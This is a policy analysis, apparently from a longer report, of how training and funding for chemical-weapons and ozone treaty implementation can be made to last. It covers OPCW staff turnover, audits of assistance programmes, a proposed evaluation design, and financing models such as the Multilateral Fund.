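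It is unclear how much trained officers teach their colleagues. In the survey of the chemical safety and security courses, 96% of participants said they had shared what they learned with colleagues or their organisation, but only 75% of National Authorities said they supported this with measures such as internal briefings or knowledge-sharing sessions. Either could answer yes after a single lunchtime talk, so these answers are weak evidence of whether anyone could take over the work. Training is more likely to survive turnover when a customs academy puts the subject in its standard curriculum than when it depends on one enthusiastic officer, because the academy will have to replace an instructor who leaves.

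### Mentoring between authorities

The OPCW also pairs National Authorities so they can exchange visits and technical support. In one such exchange, Sri Lankan officials made a return visit to Malaysia in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). In the year to July 2025, the programme was working on five new partnerships involving ten of the OPCW's 193 members.

A mentor can help with problems that no course anticipated, such as a company that refuses to supply its figures. But the relationship can depend on one person in each country. If each has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance that both are still there after two years is 32%. Each side therefore needs at least two people who know their counterparts, which is difficult for a one-person office.

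Pairing laboratories has produced a clearer result. A German military research institute worked with a forensic laboratory of Algeria's National Gendarmerie, and in April 2024 the Algerian laboratory obtained OPCW designation, which qualifies it to analyse environmental samples for the organisation. According to the OPCW's Africa bulletin, the continent now had its own designated laboratory. The German institute was not solely responsible, since Algeria supplied the laboratory and the staff. But the project aimed to improve a whole laboratory, and an external test showed that it had reached the required standard.

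Other laboratory projects still train very few people at a time. Under a British-funded project whose sixth phase ended in March 2025, laboratories in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile each sent two people on courses abroad early that year. If a laboratory loses 25% of its trained staff each year, the chance that at least one of the two is still there after five years is about 42%. Experts from the OPCW and a Spanish laboratory also visited the laboratories in Brazil and Chile to teach staff on their own instruments, which can reach people who would never get a place on a course abroad.

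### Online courses and written procedures

Online courses let a ministry train a new official without waiting for a place abroad. They also cost much less per person, so the OPCW can afford to repeat them. In the year to August 2025, it ran its online introduction to analytical chemistry twice and offered separate safety courses in English and Spanish. Fixed start dates make the courses less useful for new officials, though. The English safety course began in late April, so an official who took up a post in May had missed the start.

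When the OPCW asked past participants in its chemical safety and security courses for suggestions, 35% of the suggestions were for more regional, language-specific or online training and 36% were for more practical work and field visits. Officials can learn the reporting rules online, but preparing a contaminated soil sample takes practice in a laboratory, so the courses that are cheapest to repeat tend to teach the easier skills.

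Written procedures reduce what an office loses when someone leaves. A short manual could list the companies that handle scheduled chemicals, name a contact at each and include last year's declaration as a model. A successor could use it to complete most of a routine filing, but it would help much less with judging whether a company's figures are plausible, since experienced officials often can't explain how they noticed that something was wrong.

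The OPCW provides some of this institutional memory itself. Since 2020, members have been able to report on their legislation through an online platform, which makes it easier for the Secretariat to notice when a new answer contradicts an old one, though the platform doesn't show which is right. A country that has lost its own files can also get part of its record back from the OPCW.

### Repeat courses and service bonds

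Repeating courses is the most dependable remedy because it works even if nothing else about a ministry improves. But it is a recurrent cost with no end date, which donors often dislike. A country that trains 10 people a year and loses 25% of its trained staff annually will have about 40 trained staff in the long run. It could raise that to 50 by training 12 or 13 people a year, or by cutting the loss rate to 20%. Better pay or a promotion might reduce losses that much and, unlike an extra course place, would keep experienced staff.

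A service bond requires trained employees to stay for a set period or repay some of the cost. US law, for example, requires civil servants sent on long courses outside government to stay with their agency for at least three times the length of the training. For the nine-week Associate Programme, that would be 27 weeks, which is too short to make much difference.

A two-year bond would help more. If it stopped every departure during those two years, and people then left at 25% a year, 42% would remain after five years instead of 24%. But an industrial company that wants a chemist may pay off the bond, and a ministry that struggles to pay salaries may not pursue a former employee for the money. A worse problem is that the bond binds only the employee, so the ministry can still transfer the person a month after the course. Before paying for an expensive course, a donor could ask the ministry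 to promise to keep the trainee in a relevant post for two years, though enforcing this would mean refusing later nominations from a country that needs help.

### Turnover among those who give the help

The people who provide assistance also leave, and at the OPCW the rules require them to. The OPCW is a "non-career organisation" whose professional staff may normally serve no more than seven years in total. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. It does not apply to General Service staff, who do clerical and support work.

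Staff hired together reach the seven-year limit together, so departures are unevenly spaced. If arrivals were evenly spaced and everyone stayed the full seven years, about 14% of these staff would leave each year, and the average person would have three and a half years of experience. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure, including 21 team leaders. If the OPCW had about as many full-time inspectors that year as in 2015, when it had 143, about a quarter left in one year. Their juniors were also less experienced than usual because the pandemic had reduced their opportunities to go on inspections.

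Vacancies make the effects of turnover worse, because after a months-long gap a new arrival has no predecessor there to ask. The OPCW's internal auditor left in July 2016, and a successor arrived only in March 2017 because the first choice had turned the job down at a late stage. In the meantime, an assistant did the auditing as well as her own work. Another auditor's post had been empty from July 2015 to February 2016.

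In a 2023 decision, OPCW members conceded that the tenure policy might be limiting the Secretariat's ability to do its job. They let the Director-General extend the service of up to ten staff members, one year at a time, for up to three years. But they couldn't agree to let other former staff return. Some delegations feared that rehiring would further disadvantage regions already underrepresented in the Secretariat, because former employees would take posts that might have gone to new applicants from those regions.

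A compromise reached in March 2025 lets former staff hold up to 20 posts at any one time, normally after at least three years away (OPCW, 2025). They can serve another seven years but can return only once. A separate arrangement lets the OPCW rehire former inspectors for up to three years if it can't find anyone else qualified, as long as they fill no more than 20% of inspector posts. Members call this an "exceptional and interim measure", but they have been approving such rehiring since 2014, which suggests that the seven-year limit doesn't leave the OPCW with enough experienced inspectors.

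The tenure limit regularly opens posts to people from more countries and brings in newer technical knowledge. Former staff may also take their experience home, and an inspector who joins a National Authority after seven years in The Hague would be worth far more to it than someone who has attended a two-week course. The benefit for national capacity depends on how many return to government rather than join a company or another international organisation.

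Contracts are often much shorter than the limit. An OPCW vacancy notice on the jobs site Impactpool advertises a two-year contract with a six-month probation, and IAEA posts that depend on voluntary contributions generally start with contracts of two or three years. If a new adviser on a two-year contract needs six months to learn the job and spends the last six months looking for another, the recipient gets about one good year before it has to explain its laws and laboratories to a new adviser.

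### Officials who move within government

A government may still benefit from an official's training after the official changes jobs. Someone who moves from the National Authority to customs headquarters may help the Authority more from there, since it relies on customs for import figures. A diplomat who moves from the treaty desk at home to the embassy in The Hague will probably use the training more than before.

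Counting every transfer as a loss underestimates what training achieves, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that 25% of trained officials leave their posts each year, but two in five of them move to jobs where they still use the training. The effective loss rate is then 15%. After five years, 44% of those trained still use what they learned, compared with 24% if every departure were a loss. Training ten people a year would eventually sustain about 67 people who use the training, rather than 40.

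But the office that lost the official must still prepare the annual declaration. A former colleague now in the trade ministry may remember how, but can help only if the new official knows whom to call and the colleague's new boss allows it. OPCW reports suggest that such contacts often fail. A number of members still lack a full overview of their own laws on the Convention, which the Secretariat blames largely on poor coordination, since ministries may not tell the National Authority about changes. A new official in such a government can't count on hearing that someone in another ministry once took a course in The Hague.

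How much knowledge staff retain after a transfer also depends on the task. A lawyer who drafted the national law can still explain it years after moving to another ministry, and former trainees in the police or the health service could be valuable in a chemical emergency. An analyst who moves to a management job loses access to the instruments and soon loses some skill. The OPCW's alumni networks could help ministries find former trainees who have moved, at far less cost than training their replacements.

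## How lasting capacity is measured and how strong the evidence is

A ministry may know where all its former trainees work without knowing whether customs officers are catching the shipments they should. Similarly, the organisations that pay for training can easily record that a course took place, but they have to go back to find out what officials do three years later.

### One customs course, four results

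An organisation could report four results from the OPCW's course for customs officers who will then teach their colleagues. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the head of customs sometimes slips test papers into the normal workload, each describing a shipment of a scheduled chemical that lacks the right permit.

| What the organisation counts | Illustrative result | What remains unknown |
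|---|---|---|
| Activities held | One course, 20 officers | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Knowledge gained | Average test score rises from 50% to 85% | Whether officers use the knowledge at work |
| Tasks performed | Six months later, officers stop 14 of 20 test shipments, up from 5 before the course | Whether they will continue without support |
| Tasks still performed years later | Three years after support ends, officers stop 8 of 20 | How many they would have stopped without the course |

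All four results could be true of the same course. The customs service initially improved by nine shipments in 20 and kept three of those nine. A report published in the year of the course could include only the attendance and the test scores, because the other results came later.

Counts of activities are therefore common. In its Africa bulletin, the OPCW reports that its Africa Programme delivered 67 activities in 2024, 37 of them specific to Africa, and drew up ten new projects for outside funding. Members need such figures to check that the Secretariat did what it promised, but the figures don't measure whether participants stayed in government afterwards.

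Laboratories are easier to assess. The OPCW sends them samples to analyse, and a designated laboratory must keep passing these proficiency tests to retain its status. Twenty-five laboratories from 20 member states took part in the second test on biomedical samples in 2017, according to the OPCW's oversight report for that year. If Algeria's laboratory is still designated in 2030, that will be good evidence of durability. Laboratories know when a test is coming, however, so the results show their best performance rather than their everyday work. The OPCW has no comparable test for customs services or National Authorities.

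### What the OPCW's own evaluators found

The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits and evaluates the rest of the Secretariat. It is small, with eight budgeted posts and spending of just under EUR 1 million in 2018, and it has to cover subjects as varied as computer security and sick leave.

In 2015 the office evaluated the outreach activities of the International Cooperation and Assistance Division, which runs most of the OPCW's assistance. According to the OPCW's oversight report for 2015, the division planned its activities mainly around the money each would need, and the evaluators wanted it to think more about long-term goals. The division systematically collected feedback from participants and usually compiled statistics from it, but the evaluators had trouble identifying whether anyone then drew lessons from the feedback, planned around them and changed the courses. They also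 wanted more specific objectives, because progress towards vague ones can't be measured.

They made five recommendations and classed two as critical. One was to write a document setting out the division's goals, how it would use its resources to achieve them and how it would assess its impact. The other was to set up an evaluation system for all the division's outreach, which would define what data to collect, who would act on the lessons and how results related to costs. The OPCW's report for 2016 listed both as incomplete, and both were still open at the end of 2017.

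This evaluation is good evidence about how the division managed its work, but the published summary contains no finding on whether recipients could still do what the OPCW had taught them. A division with poor evaluation procedures may also still run excellent courses.

The office's lists of completed work include no further evaluation of assistance from 2016 to 2019. It planned to evaluate the "management of training activities" in 2017, though this title may have referred to training for the OPCW's own staff. It postponed the evaluation because the training was being reorganised, and the 2018 list doesn't include it either. According to the OPCW, the office examined the assistance division again in 2022, but the subject was gender and diversity among the staff of three divisions.

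In the meantime the office audited how the Secretariat organised evaluation in general. It recommended updating the evaluation policy, training staff in evaluation methods and giving them templates and checklists. The policy dated from 2012 and was unpublished, according to an undated profile, UNEG's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. (UNEG is the United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of evaluation offices.)

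Managers also became slower to act on the office's advice. At the end of 2015 they had carried out about 86% of its recent recommendations on all subjects. By the end of 2019 the figure was 57%, and a year later 63%, according to the OPCW. The office changed the period it counted, which may explain part of the fall. The Director-General attributed some of the delays to a lack of resources and to organisation-wide problems.

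### What participants' answers can show

The questionnaires behind the OPCW's 2025 report on Article XI improve on forms filled in on the last day of a course. Some people surveyed about chemical safety and security had probably been back at work for two years or more, so they could judge whether the course suited their jobs.

The high approval rates are harder to interpret without the number of replies. Suppose the OPCW wrote to 100 former participants, 40 replied, and 38 of those (95%) found the course relevant. The true figure would be 38% if none of the other 60 found it relevant and 98% if they all did. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left the ministry are harder to reach and less likely to be using the training.

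Even a complete set of replies would describe individuals rather than offices. An official can honestly say that a course was relevant and that she briefed her colleagues, even if her office still files its declaration six months late. The OPCW could learn more by asking each National Authority when it last performed the task without outside help and requesting a record of it. It could also publish how many people it contacted, how many replied and how many had changed jobs.

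### Two audits of the EU's centres

The best outside evidence on a whole assistance programme comes from the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending. It has twice audited the EU's Centres of Excellence, networks of officials that help other countries deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from accidents, disease or attacks. Each partner government appoints a coordinator and a national team, and eight regional secretariats link the countries. The EU budgeted €109 million for the initiative for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020.

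The European Court of Auditors (2014) examined whether the initiative, launched in 2010, *could* reduce these risks to the EU. It concluded that the initiative could, but that several elements still needed finishing. This first audit mostly covered how the EU had set up the initiative, and was too early to provide much evidence about durability.

The second audit was the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). In 2017 the auditors visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, where they interviewed officials, contractors and 15 project beneficiaries. They also sent a survey to 61 recipients, including regional secretariats, national coordinators and EU delegations, and 41 replied. By then the initiative had 58 partner countries.

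The auditors found that the European Commission had too little information to judge its own results. Outside experts had produced monitoring reports on only six of 60 projects. The Commission's research centre, which was responsible for evaluating the projects, did only desk studies and had not finished a third of them because documents were missing. Final evaluations appeared on average 19 months after a project's final report. Mid-term evaluations arrived when the projects were almost over, often too late for anyone to use the advice. Poor records also wasted money, since several projects repeated introductory courses without reusing material from earlier ones.

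The findings on durability were worse. Most were standalone projects with no longer-term plan, and the vast majority of those the auditors examined made no provision for sustaining their results. Some supplied specialised equipment to emergency services that lacked basic equipment. National budgets were small because governments had more urgent priorities. Only "a handful" of training activities had continued after their project ended, even though some projects had trained local instructors.

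That is probably the most relevant finding in either audit, but it is imprecise because the auditors don't say how many training activities they considered or how long the surviving ones had lasted. Some courses may also have ended because they had achieved their purpose.

The auditors also checked what had become of their six recommendations from 2014:

| Recommendation | Carried out by 2018? | What the auditors found |
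|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the regional secretariats | Fully | Six technical experts were supporting seven secretariats |
| Involve partner countries in projects | Fully | Since 2013, regions had proposed 20 projects and the Commission nine |
| Improve cooperation between the bodies that decide and those that carry out the work | Fully | A coordination committee was meeting about twice a year |
| Give EU delegations a larger role | Partly | Regional security officers were working in four delegations |
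| Shorten the wait between proposal and project | Partly | The wait was still more than 18 months on average |
| Concentrate money where EU security is most at risk | No | The number of partner countries had risen from 43 to 58 |

Carrying out three of six recommendations is a fair record for a complicated programme. But two of these counted as carried out because of posts and regular meetings, which don't show that a partner country had become better at handling a chemical spill. The recommendation to concentrate money also served the EU's security, which may not match what a partner country needs most. A project that gave a low-risk country a lasting capacity could still count against the initiative under that recommendation.

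The auditors concluded that the initiative had helped to reduce the risks, yet they also wrote that vague objectives and missing indicators made it impossible to assess whether countries' capacities had improved. Their favourable conclusion seems to rest on what they could observe: most partner countries had set up national teams, governments in the same region had begun to cooperate, and projects had delivered most of their planned outputs. These are plausible steps towards lower risk, but the auditors couldn't measure the risk itself.

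### American goals without a finishing line

In 2016, GAO reported a similar problem at the US Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence programme, which had absorbed the Megaports Initiative. The programme's plan set goals, but not all of them were measurable, and its performance measures didn't match the goals. GAO warned that the programme might therefore be unable to tell when it had finished its work, and could keep installing equipment after further installations had stopped doing much good.

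NNSA's count of the sites that partner countries sustained themselves also needed a target. If partners are sustaining 50 sites, that could be a good or poor result, depending on how many they were supposed to take over and whether smugglers can use a nearby crossing instead.

### How much the evidence can support

The OPCW's oversight office chooses what to audit partly by assessing risk, which is a sensible use of eight people but gives an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 30 of 100 programmes are failing, and that auditors examine 60% of the failing ones and 20% of the others. They will examine 18 failing programmes and 14 sound ones, so more than half of the audited programmes will be failing, compared with 30% of all programmes.

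Selection can also make programmes look better than they are. Two of the three countries that the European auditors visited hosted regional secretariats, so their officials had more contact with the initiative than most. Countries where a programme has collapsed may have nobody left to arrange a visit. Donors also publicise their successes. The EU's initiative gave awards for success stories, and Zambia won one for revising its laws, which led to a national counter-terrorism centre. The legal revision was an achievement, but the award doesn't show whether the centre worked well or would last.

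Visits several years after handover are rare. Most of the ports in GAO's review of Megaports had only just taken over their detectors, and in Russia American experts lost all access to the sites. Auditors usually arrive during the funding period or soon after it ends, so they tend to miss the period when the first replacement parts and the second generation of staff have to be paid for.

The evidence also lacks comparison states, so it can overstate or understate the effect of assistance. Governments that ask for help with a chemical weapons law may already be keen to pass one, and some would have passed it without a workshop. On the other hand, if trained customs officers do slightly worse after five years, the course may still have helped, because untrained officers elsewhere may have done much worse.

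These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. The finding that organisations often failed to measure lasting results is well supported, because three sets of auditors reached it separately and could check it against the organisations' own files. There is also good evidence that particular programmes neglected maintenance or follow-up. But nobody can confidently say what share of treaty training is still in use five years later, or how much would still be in use if donors changed their methods.

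### A study that would settle more

The OPCW could test its customs course at moderate cost because it can't train every country at once. Suppose 40 customs services apply for 20 places. The OPCW could pair services of similar size and chemical trade, then draw lots within each pair to decide which goes first. The other 20 would be guaranteed places later. A lottery is fairer than first come, first served, and it prevents the keenest governments from all ending up in the trained group.

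Independent assessors would run the same test in all 40 services before the course, using paperwork for shipments that officers ought to stop. They would repeat it six months after the course and two years after support ended. The waiting services would then get their training. Five years after support ended, the assessors would test the first group again to see whether it had kept its skills, though by then there would be no untrained group for comparison.

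The results might look like this:

| Time of test | Trained services stop | Waiting services stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 25% | 25% |
| Six months after the course | 70% | 30% |
| Two years after support ended | 45% | 35% |

The course's effect fell from 40 percentage points at first to 10 later, so only a quarter of it lasted. These figures subtract the progress of the waiting services, which also improved, perhaps because of new software. Without that subtraction, the trained services' gain falls from 45 points to 20, and almost half of it seems to last.

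A study of 40 countries could miss an effect that small. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with *n* services per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 × 20 × √(2/*n*) points at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 per group, that is about 18 points. Detecting 10 points would take about 63 per group, or 126 countries, two thirds of the OPCW's membership. Adjusting for each service's baseline score would reduce that number somewhat. Several organisations could also run the same test on their own courses and combine the results.

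Testing individual ports would supply larger numbers more easily, but officers who rotate between ports would carry the training into the comparison group.

The EU initiative's waiting list could have provided a comparison group. By 2017, partner countries were waiting an average of 19 months for workshops to help them assess their needs or write national action plans. If the Commission had randomly chosen the order and tested every country at the start, it could have compared the countries it had helped with those still waiting. Its needs questionnaire would have been a weak baseline, because countries assessed themselves and a government hoping for equipment has a reason to report gaps.

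At each visit the assessors should also record how many trained officers remain, whether they have taught anyone else, and who pays the recurrent costs. Otherwise they could detect a fall from 70% to 45% but not explain it. Leaving out services that refuse a later test could make the programme's effects look more durable than they were. The assessors could calculate the result once without those services and once assuming they had returned to their starting level.

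Neither the donor nor the trainers should run the tests, and the assessors should publish their measures before the first course. The money for the last visit has to be set aside at the beginning, because seven years later the grant will have closed and the officials who approved it will probably have moved on.

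## Funding arrangements meant to make capacity last

Salaries, repairs and retraining still need funding long after most grants end. Governments have tried several ways to secure that funding, each of which gives up some flexibility to make it steadier.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides how to use it | If one payer leaves | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | All members, on a fixed scale | All members | The debt remains, but cash may run out | New work waits for the next budget |
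| Unearmarked multi-year pledge | Willing donors | The organisation | A gap opens when the pledge ends | The donor can't redirect its money |
| Pooled fund | A group of donors | A board | Many recipients lose a little | The board must first agree on rules |
| Rising co-financing | Donor and recipient | Both, by agreement | The recipient's bill jumps | The schedule ignores bad years |
| Endowment | Donors, once | Trustees | Nothing, once the money is in | Large sums stay locked up |
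| Fees on firms | Regulated companies | The national government | Other firms pay more or the office shrinks | Income follows the industry's size, not the workload |
| Private donors | Foundations and companies | Donor and organisation | The activity often ends | Money goes to projects the donor likes |

### Moving programmes into the regular budget

In its November 2025 budget decision, the OPCW encourages its Secretariat and members to "gradually integrate all core programmes and activities" into the regular budget "insofar as practicable". The clause sets no date, amount or list of programmes.

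The OPCW's regular budget has little room to absorb programmes now paid for by trust and special funds. Assessed contributions rise by about EUR 875,000, or 1.1%, from 2026 to 2027, and members expected that late payments from 2024 might cancel even that increase. Absorbing all 2024 spending from these funds would take about nine increases of the same size, with nothing left for inflation. If the total stays flat, adding a programme to the regular budget means cutting something else.

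Once a programme is in the regular budget, it no longer needs to find a donor every few years, and recipients have a vote on it. But members can leave assessed contributions unpaid too, as the OPCW's arrears in 2026 showed. The CTBTO, which monitors the nuclear test ban, has the same problem. According to its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), 94 of the treaty's 187 signatories had paid their 2026 share in full by 26 July. China had paid only part.

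The OPCW decision also indicates that money is not the only constraint. It calls international cooperation and assistance "a core operational activity" but notes that the programme did not fully use its funds in some past years. Members wanted to reduce both transfers to other programmes and the practice of keeping unspent assistance money in a special fund. A bigger budget doesn't automatically supply the trainers, host and suitable candidates that a course needs.

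However, the accounts can show an underspend even when the programme was short of money, for example if the OPCW cancels a course because contributions are late. The decision calls for members to meet the programme's budget needs and for the Secretariat to deliver more promptly, so members seem to have thought both were at fault.

Regular-budget funding also pays mainly for trainers. It can keep a customs course running in The Hague for decades, but the salaries of the customs officers who attend still depend on their own countries' finance ministries.

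### Multi-year pledges

When a donor promises an unearmarked sum for three years, an organisation can hire people for that long and send them where they are most useful. If the donor then leaves, the organisation has usually had time to prepare. But the donor cannot move its money to a new emergency during those years, which is probably why few donors give this way.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raises far more in pledges than any arms control body. According to RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* (2025), the United States pledged $4.6 billion in November 2025, offering $1 for every $2 from other donors. Matching encourages others to give, but it also magnifies losses. If another donor withdraws $1 billion and nobody replaces it, the fund could lose $1.5 billion, including $500 million of the U.S. match.

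RESULTS, an advocacy group, insisted that the new pledge come on top of money that Congress had already approved but the fund was still owed. The money for a generous pledge may therefore arrive late, even when a legislature has backed it.

Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* reports that the Global Fund fell $5 billion short. The fund has concentrated its money on the poorest countries with the most disease and given middle-income countries less time to start funding their own programmes. A health ministry that was ready to take over its programmes in five years may have to do so in three because France cut its contribution.

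### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the best-known case of a treaty fund that has kept paying for national offices over several decades. The protocol, agreed in 1987, requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a gradual reduction in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced many of those chemicals but warm the climate. Since 1991 the fund has paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory or training customs officers.

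Richer members finance the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. According to the *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) by TEAP, the Protocol's technical and economic advisory panel, their shares follow the UN scale of assessments, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22% of the total. They agree on a new sum every three years. They can contribute in cash, with promissory notes or by running approved projects themselves.

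An Executive Committee split equally between developing and developed countries decides what the Multilateral Fund supports. The developing-country members for 2025 are Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo, and the developed-country members are Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States (Multilateral Fund, 2025). If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Donors can't attach their own conditions to their contributions.

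In practice, members almost never vote. In 2026 they faced a possible vote over a seat on another committee, which UNEP said would have been the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40 years.

This balance makes the fund slow to change. When members adopted the Kigali Amendment, they gave the committee two years to write guidelines on which costs of reducing HFCs it would cover. The committee began discussing them in 2017 and agreed on them in December 2024, with some matters still open. A single donor could have written its own rules in a few months. Countries could get some help before the guidelines were agreed, because the committee had approved interim rules for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners in 2023.

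### Less money from 2027

The fund's income was steady from 1994 to 2026. Members agreed on between $400 million and $526 million of new contributions for each three-year period, though inflation considerably reduced their real value.

Members approved $695 million for 2027–2029 at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. New contributions are almost a third lower than in the previous period and the lowest since the fund's first three years. TEAP had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, so the approved total covers between 41% and 58% of it.

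The large carry-over makes the cut look less severe and partly explains it. The budget for 2024–2026 had already included $429 million of older money. Donors could reasonably ask why they should give more to a fund that hadn't spent what it had, while recipients could answer that the committee's long argument over guidelines had delayed spending. Much of the carry-over will presumably be gone by 2030, and members will then have to sharply increase new contributions or accept a smaller fund.

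Pooling contributions limits the effect of losing one donor. If a donor at the 22% ceiling paid nothing in 2027–2029, the fund would lose about $79 million, or 11% of its budget. The committee could spread the shortfall across more than 140 countries, or protect the smallest grants and delay a few factory conversions.

### Grants for national ozone offices

Since 1992 the fund has helped pay for a national ozone unit in almost every developing country. This small office drafts rules, licenses imports, collects data and reports to the Montreal Protocol's secretariat. Its role is roughly that of a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The fund calls these grants "institutional strengthening", and the committee has repeatedly renewed and raised them.

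| Date | Change to the grants | Level, with 1992 as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | First grants | 100 |
| May 1996 | Three years at first, then two-year renewals if the country reports progress | 100 |
| December 2001 | Up 30% | 130 |
| July 2004 | Threshold of $30,000 a year for small users, with conditions | 130 |
| May 2015 | Up 28%, with a minimum of $42,500 a year | 166 |
| December 2022 | Up 38%, with a minimum of $60,000 a year and three-year renewals | 230 |

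The last column is the product of the general increases. American consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1992 and 2022, so the grants kept up with inflation over the whole period. However, most countries had no increase for more than 13 years after 2001.

The fund has approved about $210 million for these offices, roughly 5% of its total approvals. Spread over 146 countries and 34 years, that is about $42,000 per country per year. TEAP expects that $44.9 million will be needed for the grants in 2027–2029, or about $104,000 per country per year. The ozone grants total roughly twice what the OPCW spends on its entire assistance programme, and most of the money goes to the national offices.

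The conditions also cover staffing. To receive the 2004 increase, a small country had to assign a full-time officer to run its ozone unit and have a licensing system for imports. A fund that renews an office's grant every two or three years can demand that staff stay in post, whereas a donor that pays for a course would find it hard to demand this even a year later.

### Durability or a steadier payer

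For most ozone units, outside support has never ended. Their survival since 1992 shows that a fund can keep offices open for a generation, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if the fund closed. Romania and Croatia no longer receive grants, but both joined the European Union, which has its own ozone rules and the means to enforce them.

TEAP reports that in countries that use small amounts of these chemicals, technician training still relies mainly on the fund, apart from occasional sessions run by manufacturers. This leaves gaps in when and where people can train. Small countries have particular trouble paying for themselves because much of the work costs about the same whatever a country's size. TEAP examined one country in each of several size bands and found that such fixed tasks, including writing import rules and customs procedures, took 38% to 63% of first-stage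 HFC grants in four of the smaller bands. Those grants were worth $145,000 to $180,000. The percentages are only a rough indication because each comes from a single country.

A presentation of the fund's evaluation by UNEP (2012) suggested that the model might work for some other environmental treaties, but advised members to consider whether money for ozone offices would remain available, especially in small countries. The committee in effect responded by continuing the funding. It will review the funding levels again by the end of 2029, when the smaller budget will be running out.

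Much less is known about how well the offices work. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* counts 10,584 approved projects up to June 2026, 86% of them completed, but a completed project can lapse later. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, last assessed the fund in 2020. The fund reports that in 2025 the committee approved a new evaluation policy that separates evaluation from routine monitoring. This may lead to better evidence.

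The most serious known failure happened in China, which has a well-staffed environmental administration. After 2012, scientists detected far more of the banned chemical CFC-11 in the atmosphere than reported production could explain. According to TEAP, the Protocol's scientific panel traced much of the 2014–2017 increase to eastern China, and TEAP concluded that someone had resumed making the chemical for insulating foam. Emissions fell substantially by 2019. Scientists had found the problem with instruments outside the national reporting system, which suggests that even a permanently funded office needs an independent check.

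Permanent dependence may still be reasonable. Treaty duties continue after a donor's project ends, and $15 million a year is a small price for import controls and reporting in more than 140 countries. A poor country that can fund either an ozone officer or a nurse will probably, and rightly, choose the nurse. Donors are being honest about this as long as they don't describe the arrangement as a step towards self-reliance. Its weakness is that recipients have equal power over spending but can't make donors provide the money.

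### A co-financing schedule with a missed year

Co-financing is meant to avoid both permanent dependence and a sudden handover. The recipient pays a growing share of the cost until it pays all of it. Suppose a treaty office costs $100,000 a year, ignoring inflation, and the recipient's share starts at 10 percent and rises by ten percentage points a year. In year 6, a drought cuts tax revenue, and the government pays only $20,000 of the $60,000 it owes, leaving a $40,000 shortfall.

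Under a strict matching rule, the donor would pay $40 for every $60 from the recipient. The donor's payment would fall to about $13,300, leaving the office with $33,300 to run on. An office with two employees would probably lose at least one. The donor would save $26,700 but might then have to train a replacement.

A more flexible agreement would let the donor cover the gap and delay the rest of the schedule by a year. The table shows the original and delayed schedules in thousands of dollars.

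| Year | Recipient, as planned | Donor, as planned | Recipient, with delay | Donor, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 470 | 530 |

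The office keeps its full budget throughout, and the recipient takes over the whole cost in year 11. The delay adds $80,000, or 18%, to the donor's planned spending. It also rewards the recipient for missing a payment, so the donor might allow only one delay, or ask for proof that the ministry had requested the money.

The recipient could also protect itself by putting $8,000 a year into a reserve during the first five years, when its share is low. It would then have the missing $40,000 by year 6. But a ministry may find it difficult to keep a reserve that its finance ministry knows about.

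A schedule can also fail because the donor leaves. If the donor withdrew after year 4, the recipient's bill would rise from $40,000 to $100,000. That increase is still easier to manage than going from nothing to the full amount, as happens in many equipment handovers, because the recipient's budget already has a line for the office.

Real recipients' shares can be much smaller. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which supported former Soviet and Eastern European countries that couldn't draw on the Multilateral Fund, helped Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan with their ozone offices. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) lists $108,040 from the four governments in a project costing $1,243,040, a share of about 9%. A contribution of that size may show some commitment, but it leaves a government far from ready to pay the other 91%. The office also recommended further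 investment and capacity development in such countries to address the remaining threats to the ozone layer.

### Reserves and endowments

A reserve covers a short gap in funding, while an endowment is meant to cover costs indefinitely. The OPCW keeps reserves for its own needs, including a Working Capital Fund for when contributions arrive late. Its members also expect to hold between EUR 1.3 million and EUR 1.8 million in a fund for major capital investments. A recipient ministry rarely has a similar fund to replace a donated spectrometer.

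An endowment has to be large because only its investment income can be spent. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, it takes $3.3 million to pay out $100,000 a year indefinitely. Paying each of the OPCW's 193 members $60,000 a year, the minimum ozone grant, would require an endowment of about $386 million. Few donors would commit several times the OPCW's annual budget, and a long run of poor returns could still force cuts.

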